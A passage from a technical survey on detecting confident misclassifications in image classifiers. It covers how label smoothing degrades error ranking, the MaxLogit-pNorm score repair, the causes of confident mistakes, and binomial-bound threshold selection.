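α(1 − r − 1/C)

The push is strongest when the answer is likely to be right. Suppose two answers both have an MSP of 0.9, but one has a 5% chance of being wrong and the other 60%. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the push on the top logit is 0.085 for the first answer and 0.030 for the second, so confidence falls almost three times as fast for the more reliable answer.

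The same thing happens with actual labels. When the network's answer is right, training pushes to widen the predicted class's lead over each other class. When the answer is wrong, training pushes to close the wrong class's lead over the labelled one. Smoothing weakens both pushes by α, so the network becomes less confident in its right answers and more confident in its wrong ones than it would with ordinary training.

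This argument is about training images, most of which a large network eventually gets right, so it can't establish by itself what happens on new images. To test that, Xia and colleagues trained networks from scratch and changed only α. On ImageNet, smoothing slightly reduced the error rate when they accepted nearly all the answers, but raised it when they accepted only the most confident ones. Keeping the error rate to 1% would have meant withholding almost every answer from any of the smoothed networks.

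The harm was greater on images unlike the training data. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with 50,889 sketches of the same classes and accepted the 10% of answers with the highest MSP. The table shows how many of those 9,088 answers were wrong.

| α | Errors, ResNet-50 | Errors, ViT-S/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 168 (1.8%) | 125 (1.4%) |
| 0.1 | 470 (5.2%) | 260 (2.9%) |
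| 0.2 | 774 (8.5%) | 357 (3.9%) |
| 0.3 | 905 (10.0%) | 548 (6.0%) |

Most of ResNet-50's additional errors were on sketches, where the count rose from 74 to 647. Smoothing also made these networks accept more sketches overall.

Xia and colleagues repeated the ImageNet experiment with Gini and entropy. Both deteriorated much as MSP did, and MSP remained slightly the best of the three. Smoothing also harmed the ranking in a network that labels each pixel of a street scene. Both the smoothed and ordinary versions of the network mistook part of a pavement for road, but the smoothed version was extremely confident while the ordinary version was much less certain. The effect was weaker on small two-class tables of customer data, perhaps because the networks fitted those more evenly.

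Label smoothing is so common in ImageNet training that some papers don't mention it. Xia and colleagues found it in the training code of the EfficientNet, Swin and ConvNeXt families, among others, and many of these networks ranked errors poorly in the earlier surveys. The same three families gained most from CANARY in Shin and Kim's experiments, so part of the gain may come from correcting for smoothing. However, the surveys can't separate the effect of smoothing from that of mixup, because many of these networks were trained with both.

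### Mixup and training for calibration

Mixup creates training images by blending pairs of existing ones, along with their labels. A blend of 70% of a cat photograph and 30% of a dog photograph has a target of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog. As with smoothing, the target probability is rarely 1. Zhu and colleagues found in two studies, which Xia and colleagues cite, that mixup can also worsen the ranking of errors. It is not yet known whether the gradient argument extends to mixup.

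According to Cattelan and Silva, Zhu and colleagues also showed that training or tuning for calibration can harm the ranking. Lowering confidence in both right and wrong answers can improve calibration without improving the ranking. Label smoothing lowers confidence mostly in the right answers.

The conflict appears even in the choice of a single temperature. Cattelan and Silva fitted one temperature for calibration and another for the lowest AURC on each of their 84 classifiers:

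| Score | Average calibration error (ECE) | Average gain in normalized AURC |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, unchanged | 0.131 | 0 |
| MSP, temperature fitted for calibration | 0.030 | 0.037 |
| MSP, temperature fitted for AURC | 0.104 | 0.058 |

The first temperature almost removes the calibration error, but the second improves the ranking 1.5 times as much. Fitting the temperature to AURC is therefore better for an operator who only needs to withhold doubtful answers. The best temperatures were generally below 1, which reduces the influence of unlikely classes on MSP. Galil and colleagues fitted temperatures for calibration and saw the same pattern, with AUROC usually rising when the temperature was below 1 and tending to fall when it was above 1.

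Training can also be aimed at the ranking itself. Zhu and colleagues proposed FMFP, which, like SAM, looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the loss much. The correctness ranking loss, CRL, instead trains the network to be more confident on images that it has classified correctly more often during training. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, list the following AUROCs for convolutional networks:

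| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.8 | 87.0 |
| CRL | 93.5 | 87.8 |
| FMFP | 94.8 | 88.3 |

FMFP's gains of 2.0 and 1.3 points are many times larger than any reliable difference between Gini and MSP on these images. But training for flat minima, as FMFP does, does not cancel the effect of label smoothing. Xia and colleagues trained their ViT-S/16 with SAM, which also seeks flat minima, and its errors in the mixed test still doubled with label smoothing at α = 0.1.

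### Repairing the score after training

Retraining a large network is expensive, so Cattelan and Silva looked for a repair that needs only its logits. Their method, MaxLogit-pNorm, works as follows:

1. Centre the image's logits by subtracting their mean from each one.
2. Compute the p-norm of the centred logits, (Σ |zᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). A larger p gives more weight to the largest values.
3. Divide the largest centred logit by this norm. The result is the new confidence score.
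4. Repeat this on a set of labelled images for whole-number values of p up to 10, and keep the p with the lowest AURC. If none of them beats MSP, keep MSP.

Here is the calculation for two images with five classes and p = 4:

| Step | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 11, 8, −3, −3, −3 | 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 |
| Mean | 2 | 2 |
| Centred logits | 9, 6, −5, −5, −5 | 3, 0, −1, −1, −1 |
| Sum of fourth powers | 9,732 | 84 |
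| 4-norm | 9.93 | 3.03 |
| Repaired score | 0.906 | 0.991 |
| MSP | 0.953 | 0.905 |

On both images, the predicted class's logit is 3 higher than the runner-up's. MSP rates the prediction on image A as more confident because the three least likely classes on image B still hold 5% of the probability. The repaired score rates the prediction on image B as more confident because the runner-up's logit there is only average, while on image A it is two thirds of the top logit.

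The better order depends on the network, but with 1,000 classes, the unlikely classes can badly distort MSP. In EfficientNet-B3, the 900 or so least likely classes together contributed twice as much to the MSP formula as the second most likely class. With MaxLogit-pNorm they contributed about 2% as much as the second most likely class, and with a tuned temperature, 0.5% as much.

The method also works when a service returns only probabilities, because their logarithms equal the logits minus a constant, and centring removes that constant. It doesn't work with two classes, because the centred logits are then always equal and opposite, so the repaired score is 2^(−1/p) for every image.

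Xia and colleagues explain why the repair suits smoothed networks. Among answers with the same MSP, the wrong ones tended to have a higher top logit than the right ones, as the gradient argument predicts. Networks trained without smoothing showed hardly any difference. Dividing by the norm lowers the confidence of answers with a high top logit, which moves the errors back down the ranking.

Their proof of this last step assumes that all the logits rise by the same amount, a change that centring cancels. They also discuss a more realistic case, in which only the few leading logits rise while the rest stay near zero. Centring then changes little, and in their measurements the repaired score did fall as the top logit rose.

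### How much the repair helps

The repair, with p chosen on 5,000 labelled images, lowered normalized AURC by more than 0.01 on 58 of Cattelan and Silva's 84 classifiers. On EfficientNet-V2-XL, normalized AURC fell from 0.440 to 0.169 and AUROC rose from 77.3% to 87.4%. No threshold on MSP could bring this network's error rate below about 5%, but with the repaired score an operator could accept 55% of its answers at an error rate of 2%.

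The average gain over all 84 classifiers was 0.069, compared with 0.058 for the best temperature. This average assumes that the operator keeps MSP wherever the repair brings no clear gain. On VGG16, for example, the repair would have raised normalized AURC from 0.184 to 0.202.

The repair's advantage grows when labels are scarce, because tuning it means comparing only a few values of p. With 500 labelled images, the average gain was 0.067 for MaxLogit-pNorm and 0.052 for MSP with a tuned temperature. The choice of score hardly matters once the logits are normalized, since MSP, Gini and entropy then all gave an average gain of 0.068.

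After the repair, networks of similar accuracy separate their errors from their correct predictions about equally well. RegNetX-1.6GF's AUROC rises from 79.9% to 87.2%, which narrows its gap to the ViT-B/16 trained with SAM from 8.3 points to 1.0. Cattelan and Silva also report an almost perfect correlation between accuracy and AURC, but this is weaker evidence because AURC improves with accuracy.

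The gains also hold under moderate changes in the images. For a ResNet-50 with 80.8% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, Cattelan and Silva measured how many answers an operator could accept on changed images while keeping that accuracy. They chose the temperature and p using only ordinary images. ImageNetV2 is a newer set of photographs collected in the same way as ImageNet's test images.

| Images | MSP | MSP, tuned temperature | MaxLogit-pNorm |
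|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 76.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| Corrupted, strength 2 of 5 | 52.3% | 55.9% | 58.6% |

Even with the repair, rankings were worse on the changed images than on ordinary ones, by about as much as would be expected from the fall in accuracy.

### Classifiers that use text

Vision-language models learn from images paired with captions. The best known, CLIP, uses one network to turn an image into a list of numbers and another to do the same for a text such as "a photo of a cat". To classify an image, it compares the image with one text per class and applies the softmax to the similarities. This requires no labelled examples, so researchers call it zero-shot classification. Galil and colleagues found CLIP models well calibrated. The best one, which had an extra layer trained on labelled images, had an ECE of 1.3%, lower than that of 96% of the classifiers in the survey.

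Zeng and colleagues kept MSP as the score and changed how the model learns the texts. In prompt learning, the words around each class name become adjustable numbers, and training fits them to a few labelled images per class while the rest of the model stays fixed. They also took several random crops of each image and used the crop that least resembled its class, which may show mostly background, as an example the model should be unsure about. Training pushed this crop away from all the class texts and towards a set of "negative" texts that stand for no class.

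The table compares the AUROC of their method on ImageNet with that of CoOp, an ordinary form of prompt learning.

| Labelled images per class | CoOp | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.6 | 81.9 |
| 4 | 82.2 | 82.5 |
| 16 | 82.8 | 83.1 |

Zero-shot CLIP scored 69.7%, so nearly all of the improvement comes from prompt learning. The crops and negative texts add about 0.3 points. When Zeng and colleagues removed them from their method, the AUROC with four images per class fell by only 0.1 points, to 82.4%. Even with 16 images per class, a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers would also accept 68% of the errors with their method and 69% with CoOp.

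The low zero-shot figure may be partly due to the temperature. CLIP's similarities lie between −1 and 1, and Zeng and colleagues give 1 as their default temperature. If they used that value for the zero-shot score, the MSP of a 1,000-class model could not exceed 0.01, and it would rank images mostly by the average gap between the top class and the others.

Tests on changed images gave similarly small differences between the methods. With 16 images per class, the AUROC was 77.4% on ImageNet-A's difficult photographs, against 77.2% for CoOp, and 88.4% on ImageNet-R's drawings and sculptures, against 88.3%. The reported gain on hand-drawn sketches is larger, at 84.0% against 82.9%, but doubtful. The difference between CoOp's AURC and its excess AURC implies an accuracy of about 71% on sketches, the same as on ordinary photographs. CoOp's other results on the two sets are also almost identical,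 so some of the sketch results may come from the wrong images.

On the small CIFAR images, prompt learning with a few examples per class roughly matched a convolutional network trained on the full dataset. Zeng and colleagues' method had an AUROC of 93.1% on CIFAR-10 and 87.0% on CIFAR-100, more than one percentage point below FMFP on both.

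## Cases of confident mistakes

Classifiers give many of their wrong answers a probability above 0.9. The image may resemble the wrong class, have a misleading background or show something the classifier never learned. Some apparent mistakes are correct predictions on mislabeled images. All four softmax uncertainty scores are close to zero for a confident mistake, so detecting one requires the size of the logits, the network's internal features or information from outside the classifier.

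### How common they are

Researchers usually report or plot the average confidence of wrong answers, and rarely count the errors above a fixed confidence. The average is a poor guide to that count. Hendrycks and Gimpel's average of 0.80 on CIFAR-10 could mean that every error had a confidence of 0.80, or that 60% of the errors had a confidence of 1.0 and the rest 0.5.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) gives enough detail for an estimate. Its ResNet-18 classifier is 92.92% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test images, which leaves 708 errors. The table shows how many of these errors are among the answers with the highest MSP.

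| Most confident answers | Errors among them | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 1% |
| 70% | 43 | 6% |
| 80% | 98 | 14% |
| 84.8% | 175 | 25% |
| 90% | 283 | 40% |

These are ranks, but the spread of MSP values links them to confidence. On 1,000 held-out images, MSP had a mean of 0.981 and a standard deviation of 0.074. If u is 1 − MSP, then u(1 − u) averaged 0.0132. With ten classes, MSP can't be below 0.1, so u(1 − u) is at least 0.09 for any image with an MSP of 0.9 or less. At most 0.0132/0.09 of the images, or 15%, can therefore have had an MSP that low. If the test images were similar, the most confident 85% all had an MSP above 0.9 and included at least about a quarter of the errors. The same calculation gives no useful limit for an MSP of 0.99.

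Those 175 errors were 2% of the classifier's 8,480 most confident answers, so an operator would rarely see a confident mistake. A tester who relied on uncertainty to find every error would still miss many.

Some networks routinely give answers with a confidence above 0.99. *ADS-C* (2026) lists the median MSP over all answers, right and wrong: above 0.99999 for a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.9996 for a ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet and 0.994 for a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. A wrong answer from the CIFAR-10 network with a confidence of 0.999 would be in the less confident half of its answers. Other classifiers make many of their errors at moderate confidence. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) plots the errors of a retinal-scan classifier, which include a group with a confidence between about 0.5 and 0.8.

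Two studies of unusual images allow further estimates. *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts* (Lu, Osband and colleagues, 2022) counted wrong answers given with confidence above 0.95 on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (Chen, Xiao and Fang, 2026) tested classifiers on classes they had not learned, so every accepted answer was wrong. These classifiers used DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, with a new last layer for the known classes.

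| Images | Classifier | Accuracy | Wrong answers with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 93% | at least about 25% above 0.9 |
| ImageNet-A | ResNets with 50 to 200 layers | below 10% | below 6% above 0.95 |
| Unknown bird species | DINOv2 | at least 89% on known species | 37% at 0.9 or more |
| Unknown aircraft types | DINOv2 | at least 72% on known types | 36% at 0.9 or more |
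| Unknown ImageNet classes | DINOv2 | at least 77% on known classes | 28% at 0.9 or more |

The last three percentages follow from two figures that Chen and colleagues report. For birds, an MSP threshold accepted 16.3% of all the unknown images and 44.2% of those with a confidence of at least 0.9. It rejected some images above 0.9, so the threshold must have been higher than 0.9, and every image it accepted had a confidence above 0.9. Images with a confidence of at least 0.9 therefore made up 0.163/0.442, or 37%, of all the unknown images.

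### An image that looks typical of the wrong class

ImageNet-A is the best-known collection of unaltered photographs that fool classifiers. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built it for *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) by downloading photographs of 200 ImageNet classes from websites such as iNaturalist and Flickr. They discarded every photograph that either of two ResNet-50 networks classified correctly in any of ten crops, or for which either network gave the true class a probability above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed this filter, and the researchers chose 80 of those. They estimate that people recognize about 90% of the collection's 7,500 images, while a DenseNet-121 recognizes about 2%.

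Many of the errors occur because the network associates a feature too broadly with one class. It can label an image with thin radiating lines as a harvestman, a long-legged relative of spiders, or a tricycle as a bicycle. In a video of a swimming alligator, the predictions changed from frame to frame and included "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel".

Softmax scores rank confident mistakes poorly. In Shin and Kim's tests on ImageNet-A, maximum softmax probability (MSP) had an AUROC of 68.4% for ViT-B/16 and 55.4%, barely better than chance, for ResNet-50. Gini impurity performed about the same, at 68.2% and 55.8%.

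Lu and colleagues found an average confidence of only 34% to 42% on ImageNet-A, even though they let the classifiers choose among just 200 classes. The low AUROCs therefore don't mean that most of the errors are confident, and the examples with 99% confidence that Hendrycks and colleagues show are unusual. MSP probably separates errors from correct predictions so badly because the classifiers are also unsure about the few images they get right.

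*Bayes-TrEx* (2020) describes a confident mistake by a classifier that counts objects in computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. The classifier was highly confident that one scene contained a cube, but the scene had none. A heat map of the pixels that influenced the prediction highlighted a shiny red cylinder at the front. When the researchers removed the cylinder, the confidence fell to 29%.

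CANARY misses images whose features are fully typical of the wrong class, but Shin and Kim argue that many difficult photographs also have some unusual features. On ImageNet-A, however, AUROC rose by only 0.2 points for ViT-B/16 and ResNet-50 and 1.1 points for Swin-B.

Adding a cruder distance measure can make error prediction worse. Gogulapati fitted a score that combined MSP and entropy with the distance from an image's features to the average for the predicted class. Errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers rose from 8 to 34, and AUROC fell from about 92% to 88%. The test covered only one network on CIFAR-10, but the harm was greatest among the most confident predictions, where the distance was supposed to help.

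### A misleading background or other shortcut

A classifier learns features that occur with a label in its training images, whether or not they belong to the object. Hendrycks and colleagues found that networks associate hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. A photograph of an empty feeder can therefore raise the hummingbird logit much as a real hummingbird would. If no other class has a logit close to it, all four scores will be low even though the prediction is wrong.

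*Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) describes an experiment in which a classifier relied on fur colour as a shortcut. It was trained on images of cats with light fur and dogs with dark fur, and it then labelled dogs with light fur as cats, with high confidence. Colour alone separated the two classes in the training images, so the network could classify those images correctly without learning the animals' shapes.

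Backgrounds have been studied most systematically. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Networks trained on backgrounds alone were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. Replacing a background from the object's own class with one from a random class lowered accuracy by 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and by 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine classes.

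Xiao and colleagues also found that 87.5% of the objects had at least one background that made a network predict the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, because they tried many backgrounds for each object. They measured accuracy, not confidence, so the experiment shows that backgrounds cause errors but not how many of those errors are confident.

Training on images of objects with random backgrounds can make a network rely less on the background. One network trained this way was 17.3 percentage points more accurate on such images than an ordinary network, but less accurate on the original photographs.

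Another remedy is to locate the object first. In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) reached 53.95% accuracy on ImageNet-A with object detectors, which locate objects as well as naming them. In *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021), reducing the influence of the background raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 2.8 points. Detectors also learn from boxes people have drawn around objects, so some of their larger gain may come from that extra information. Backgrounds clearly explain some of ImageNet-A's difficulty, but these two results don't show how much.

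### Wrong labels in the training set

Large networks can fit nearly all of their training labels, including the wrong ones. Gogulapati's ResNet-18 finished training with an average loss of 0.0068. An image adds at least 0.69 to the total loss if the network gives its labelled class a probability below one half, so this can have happened for at most 0.0068/0.69, or about 1%, of the training images. The network had learned the labels of the rest, including any that were wrong.

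If the training set includes a photograph of a wolf labelled "husky", the classifier may later predict "husky" with a probability near 1 for a very similar photograph. Such a mistake is hard to document because an investigator has to trace it to particular training images.

Comparing the new photograph with its nearest training image would support the wrong prediction, since that image has the same wrong label. CANARY measures the distance to the 100th nearest image of the predicted class, so one or two mislabelled photographs should have little influence. But if the training set labels many wolves as huskies, a wolf will look like a typical husky by this measure too.

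The better remedy is to find the wrong labels. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) describes simple consistency rules for a model's output, for example that an object in a video shouldn't vanish and reappear a moment later. Such rules also exposed errors in labels that people had assigned.

### An ambiguous image with a sharp answer

Some images fit two classes. A smudged digit may be a 4 or a 9, and a photograph may contain both a fish and a person. If labelers would split evenly between the two classes, the ideal output is 0.5 for each. But a training set usually has one label per image, and a network that fits those labels closely can learn to put nearly all the probability on one class, even for new images that are ambiguous. If it outputs 0.99 and 0.01 for such an image, the Gini score is 0.02 instead of 0.50.

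Jaeger and colleagues examined the most overconfident errors of a CIFAR-100 classifier that had learned broad classes, including "fish" and "people", and was tested on new subtypes. Some of these errors were on photographs that showed both a fish and a person. The researchers attribute these errors to the labels rather than the confidence score, because either answer describes something in the picture.

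A smudged digit is a different problem, because it has one correct label but the image doesn't show which. The classifier should be uncertain here, so a confident output is a fault. One remedy is to train on labels from several people, so that the target is spread across classes when they disagree. Feature distances are less promising, since an ambiguous 4 may be close to many training images of both 4s and 9s.

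### An unfamiliar object or a meaningless pattern

Softmax probabilities only compare the known classes with one another. They add up to one even if the image belongs to none of those classes, so a bird of an unknown species can receive a probability of 0.99 for "nighthawk" just because every other known species fits much worse.

Classifiers can also be confident about meaningless patterns. Hendrycks and Gimpel gave random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%. Its confidence was usually even higher for real digits, so maximum softmax probability (MSP) still separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 90%. For printed letters, the average confidence was 92%, and the AUROC for separating them from digits was 85%. The theorem about ReLU networks concerns noise-like inputs far from the training data, but unknown objects that resemble a known class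 are a greater danger in practice.

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from 2,000 photographs of objects outside the 1,000 classes that ImageNet classifiers usually learn. They kept only images that a ResNet-50 classified with high confidence. One example is a *T. rex*, which resembles the triceratops that the classifier had learned. Lu and colleagues found that ResNets were more confident on average about these images than about ordinary ones, even when they averaged 30 networks. Selecting images this way explains part of the result, since other ResNets are likely to share the ResNet-50's confusions. ImageNet-O can therefore be used to find a weakness but not to estimate how common it is.

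To catch these mistakes, Chen and colleagues ask whether the training images of the predicted class support the answer. Their method, EGUR-A, compares the new image's features with those of the training images in four ways:

- the distance to the nearest images of the predicted class
- that distance divided by the distance to the nearest images of any other class
- the share of the closest training images that belong to the predicted class
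- how much closer the image is to the average of the predicted class than to the next class average

Each check gives a value from 0 to 1, and the risk is 1 minus the lowest value. If the values are 0.8, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1, the risk is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. EGUR-A then takes a weighted average of this risk and a second one, which measures how far the features lie outside the main directions of variation in the training images. If the first risk has a weight of 0.8 and the second risk is 0.3, the total is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

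The table shows the share of unknown images classified with confidence of 0.9 or more that each score accepted. Energy is based on the overall size of the logits, and ViM uses features outside the main directions. The thresholds are set so that every score rejects the same share of known images.

| Images | Known images rejected | MSP | Energy | ViM | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26.1% | 33.3% | 24.6% | 19.8% |
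| Aircraft | 70% | 32.6% | 46.6% | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet classes | 24% | 84.7% | 44.1% | 36.0% | 33.6% |

EGUR-A accepted the fewest in every row, but it also rejected 70% of the aircraft that the classifier knows, which few operators could tolerate. On the aircraft and ImageNet classes, ViM achieved most of the improvement over MSP without any comparison with the predicted class. That comparison seems most useful for birds.

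Chen and colleagues also warn that better features can make the problem worse. On aircraft, the share of confident unknown images that an MSP threshold accepted rose from 48% with a ResNet-50 to 87% with DINOv2. However, the ResNet-50's threshold was so strict, or its features so poor, that only 10% of the known aircraft were accepted and correctly classified, compared with 50% for DINOv2. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of better features from the effect of accepting more images.

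### Deliberate manipulation

Attacks that alter an image as little as possible usually leave the classifier's probability spread across classes, such as 0.51 and 0.49. DeepGini ranks such images first for testing, which made the errors easier to find in some tests.

Other attacks continue until the wrong class has nearly all the probability, and then no score based on the spread of the probabilities can detect the error. This is why MSP did worse than random on attacked images in Kalita and Singh's tests. An attacker can also change only the confidence, leaving every predicted class, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged.

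*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) compares ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with ones trained to resist attacks. Most of the ordinary networks were highly confident in right and wrong answers alike. The resistant networks were generally less confident, and much less overconfident under attack. Lower confidence doesn't by itself help separate right answers from wrong ones, because it may fall equally for both. Resistance to small alterations also doesn't protect against difficult natural images, and Hendrycks and colleagues found that this kind of training lowered accuracy on their photographs.

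### Mistakes in the test labels

If a test image of a cat has the label "dog", a classifier that answers "cat" with a probability of 0.99 seems to have made a confident mistake. Such images can severely distort a comparison of uncertainty scores when the classifier is accurate. Suppose a classifier gets 400 of 10,000 images wrong and its uncertainty score has a true AUROC of 95%. If 100 of the labels (1%) are wrong, about 96 right answers count as errors. The classifier is as confident in these answers as in its other right answers, so each has only an even chance of ranking as more uncertain than another right answer. The measured AUROC is then (400 × 0.95 + 96 × 0.5)/496, or 86%, which is nine points below the true value.

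ImageNet's labels have been revised several times. Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) report in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* that the best models exceed 95% accuracy with improved labels and evaluation rules, compared with 80% to 87% for the classifiers in the previous section. The difference comes partly from newer models and partly from rules that accept more than one right answer for an image. They also sorted the remaining errors of over 900 models by type and found that the share of severe errors drops markedly as accuracy rises.

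Wrong labels are especially frequent among confident errors. *On Evaluation of Vision Datasets and Models using Human Competency Frameworks* (2024) compares ImageNet's original labels with a later set of corrected ones. Images on which a model was not overconfident had almost no label errors, and the share of label errors rose with overconfidence, though less steeply for some models than for others. Inspecting the images behind confident errors can therefore help separate classifier mistakes from label errors.

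Some successful attacks are label problems. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), people looked at ImageNet photographs that an attack had altered until a network changed its answer, and they agreed with 22% of the new answers. Because the alterations were slight, many of the photographs in that 22% probably already contained the object in the network's new answer.

Checking only the apparent errors will make the corrected accuracy slightly too high, because it can find correct predictions that were counted as wrong but not wrong predictions that match a wrong label. A fair check also includes a random sample of the predictions that seemed correct.

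### What another reading of the output can catch

The energy score, ln Σ exp(zᵢ), depends on the overall level of the logits, whereas the softmax probabilities do not. Adding 5 to every logit raises the score by 5 and leaves the probabilities unchanged. When the classifier is confident, the score is almost equal to the largest logit. An unfamiliar image may produce small logits that still differ enough to give an MSP near 1, and the low energy score can then indicate that the image is unfamiliar.

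Akhavan Attar and colleagues compare two CIFAR-100 predictions. A correct one had a confidence of 1.0 and an energy score of 32.49. A wrong one, where the true class was only the 27th most probable, had a confidence of 0.998 and an energy score of 14.08. The energy score, which is computed from the logits, separates the two much more clearly than confidence does, which would help an operator who accepts every prediction with confidence above 0.99. But MSP also ranks these two predictions correctly, so the example doesn't establish that energy ranks errors better.

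On average, energy ranks mistakes on changed images worse than maximum softmax probability (MSP) does. Over the 77 sets of changed images that Shin and Kim used, energy had an AUROC of 77.4% with ViT-B/16 and 67.5% with EfficientNet-B4, while MSP had 85.4% and 83.2%. For unknown classes, the results are mixed. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, energy nearly halved the number of confident mistakes on the ImageNet classes but produced more than MSP did on birds and aircraft.

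An operator who can run the classifier repeatedly or see inside it can get more information, such as how much an image must change before the classifier's answer changes. *RAT* (2025) compares this distance with other scores among high-confidence answers only. The AUROC of every score fell as the minimum confidence rose, as expected when low-confidence errors are excluded, but it fell least for the distance. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, 2021) used a similar idea to search for confident mistakes, and found errors more often than the classifier's confidence implied.

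Another option is to set a separate threshold for each new image by combining the outputs for a few similar earlier images. In *Proximity-Based Evidence Retrieval for Uncertainty-Aware Neural Networks*, Gharoun, Khorshidi and colleagues (2025) found that this left fewer confident mistakes on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than a single threshold on entropy.

Information from outside the image can catch errors at any confidence level. The consistency rules in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* found mistakes in video that the model had made with confidence as high as the 94th percentile. These rules don't need probabilities, but they need a sequence of images or other information to check the answer against.

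The table sorts the causes by whether the output of a single run could be enough.

| Cause | Another reading of the same output | Other information that may help |
|---|---|---|
| Image typical of the wrong class | Unlikely to help, because the logits are typical too | A person, or a different kind of measurement |
| Misleading background | Unlikely to help if the background alone produces large logits | The object's location, or training on varied backgrounds |
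| Memorized wrong label | Unlikely to help | A check of the training labels |
| Ambiguous image | Helps only if the second class keeps a fairly high logit | Labels from several people |
| Unfamiliar object or pattern | Sometimes helps, if the logits are small overall | Features of the training images |
| Attack with the smallest change | The ordinary softmax scores usually suffice | None needed in most cases |
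| Attack with high confidence | Unreliable, because an attacker can target the logits too | Altered copies of the image, unless the attacker anticipates them |
| Wrong test label | Can't help, because the answer is right | A second look at the image |

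## Setting a threshold, and records from use

An operator who accepts a classifier's confident answers and refers the rest to a person must choose a confidence threshold, even when the answers are ranked well. The usual method is to label a sample of images, count the errors above each candidate threshold and allow for chance variation in the count. The resulting guarantee on the error rate holds only for images from the same source as the sample. Wildlife surveys already use confidence to decide which labels to accept, often at new sites where accuracy is lower, and some of their records don't include an error rate for the accepted labels.

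### Why a ranking is not enough

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't be used to set a threshold. Squaring every MSP leaves the AUROC unchanged, but a threshold of 0.9 would have to become 0.81 to select the same images. A risk-coverage curve links thresholds to error rates, but only for the labelled images used to compute it.

The simplest approach is to choose the lowest threshold at which the labelled sample meets the target error rate. But a sample can meet the target by chance when the true error rate is higher. If 5% of the answers above a threshold are wrong, a sample of 100 of them will contain two errors or fewer about 12% of the time. An operator who compares many thresholds and keeps the most favourable one is especially likely to choose one that met the target by chance.

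### The binomial upper limit

The algorithm in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* replaces the observed error rate with an upper limit. Suppose a threshold accepts m labelled images, of which k are errors. If the true error rate among accepted answers were b, the chance of seeing k errors or fewer would be the left side of this equation:

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) × bʲ × (1 − b)^(m − j) = δ

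C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of m, and δ is the risk of being wrong that the operator will tolerate. The left side falls as b rises, so only one value of b solves the equation, and this is the upper limit. If the error rate were any higher, the probability of seeing so few errors would be below δ. For two errors in 100 images and δ = 0.05, the limit is 6.2%, which is too high for a 5% target. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)^m = δ, and 100 images give a limit of 3.0%.

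The algorithm then searches for the threshold that accepts the most answers:

1. Sort the labelled images by confidence and put the threshold at the middle one.
2. Compute the upper limit for the accepted images, using δ divided by the number of steps in the search.
3. If the limit is below the target, lower the threshold to accept more images. Otherwise, raise it.
4. Repeat, halving the remaining range each time. For 5,000 images this takes 13 steps.

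Each limit fails with a probability of at most δ/13, so the chance that any of the 13 fails is at most δ. However, the proof has a gap because it treats each threshold as fixed in advance, while the search picks each one based on the errors at the previous one. Dividing δ by the number of thresholds the search could reach, instead of the number it visits, would close the gap.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm with δ = 0.001. On CIFAR-10, with a target error rate of 1%, it accepted 78.6% of the test images, and the classifier was wrong on 0.92% of those. The error rate on accepted test images stayed below the target in every experiment they list, including those on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

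But the limits they print are too low. For the 1% target, the threshold accepted about 3,911 labelled images with 31 errors. Their formula gives an upper limit of about 1.5% for those counts, but they list 0.99%. Their best-known result is a guaranteed error rate of 2% on almost 60% of ImageNet images, counting an answer as right if the true class is among the five most probable. The formula gives about 2.3% for that result. The thresholds worked on the test images, but the published counts don't support 99.9% confidence in the targets.

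### ShiftGuard as a worked example

Gogulapati's ShiftGuard avoids the gap in the proof by fixing all its candidate thresholds before using any of the labels that test them. The candidates are 21 evenly spaced percentiles of each score on a separate set of 1,000 images. With five scores and three sizes of labelled sample, this makes 315 rules. ShiftGuard divides the total risk of 0.05 equally among them, so each upper limit may fail with a probability of about 0.00016. Among the rules whose upper limit meets the target, it selects the one that accepts the most images.

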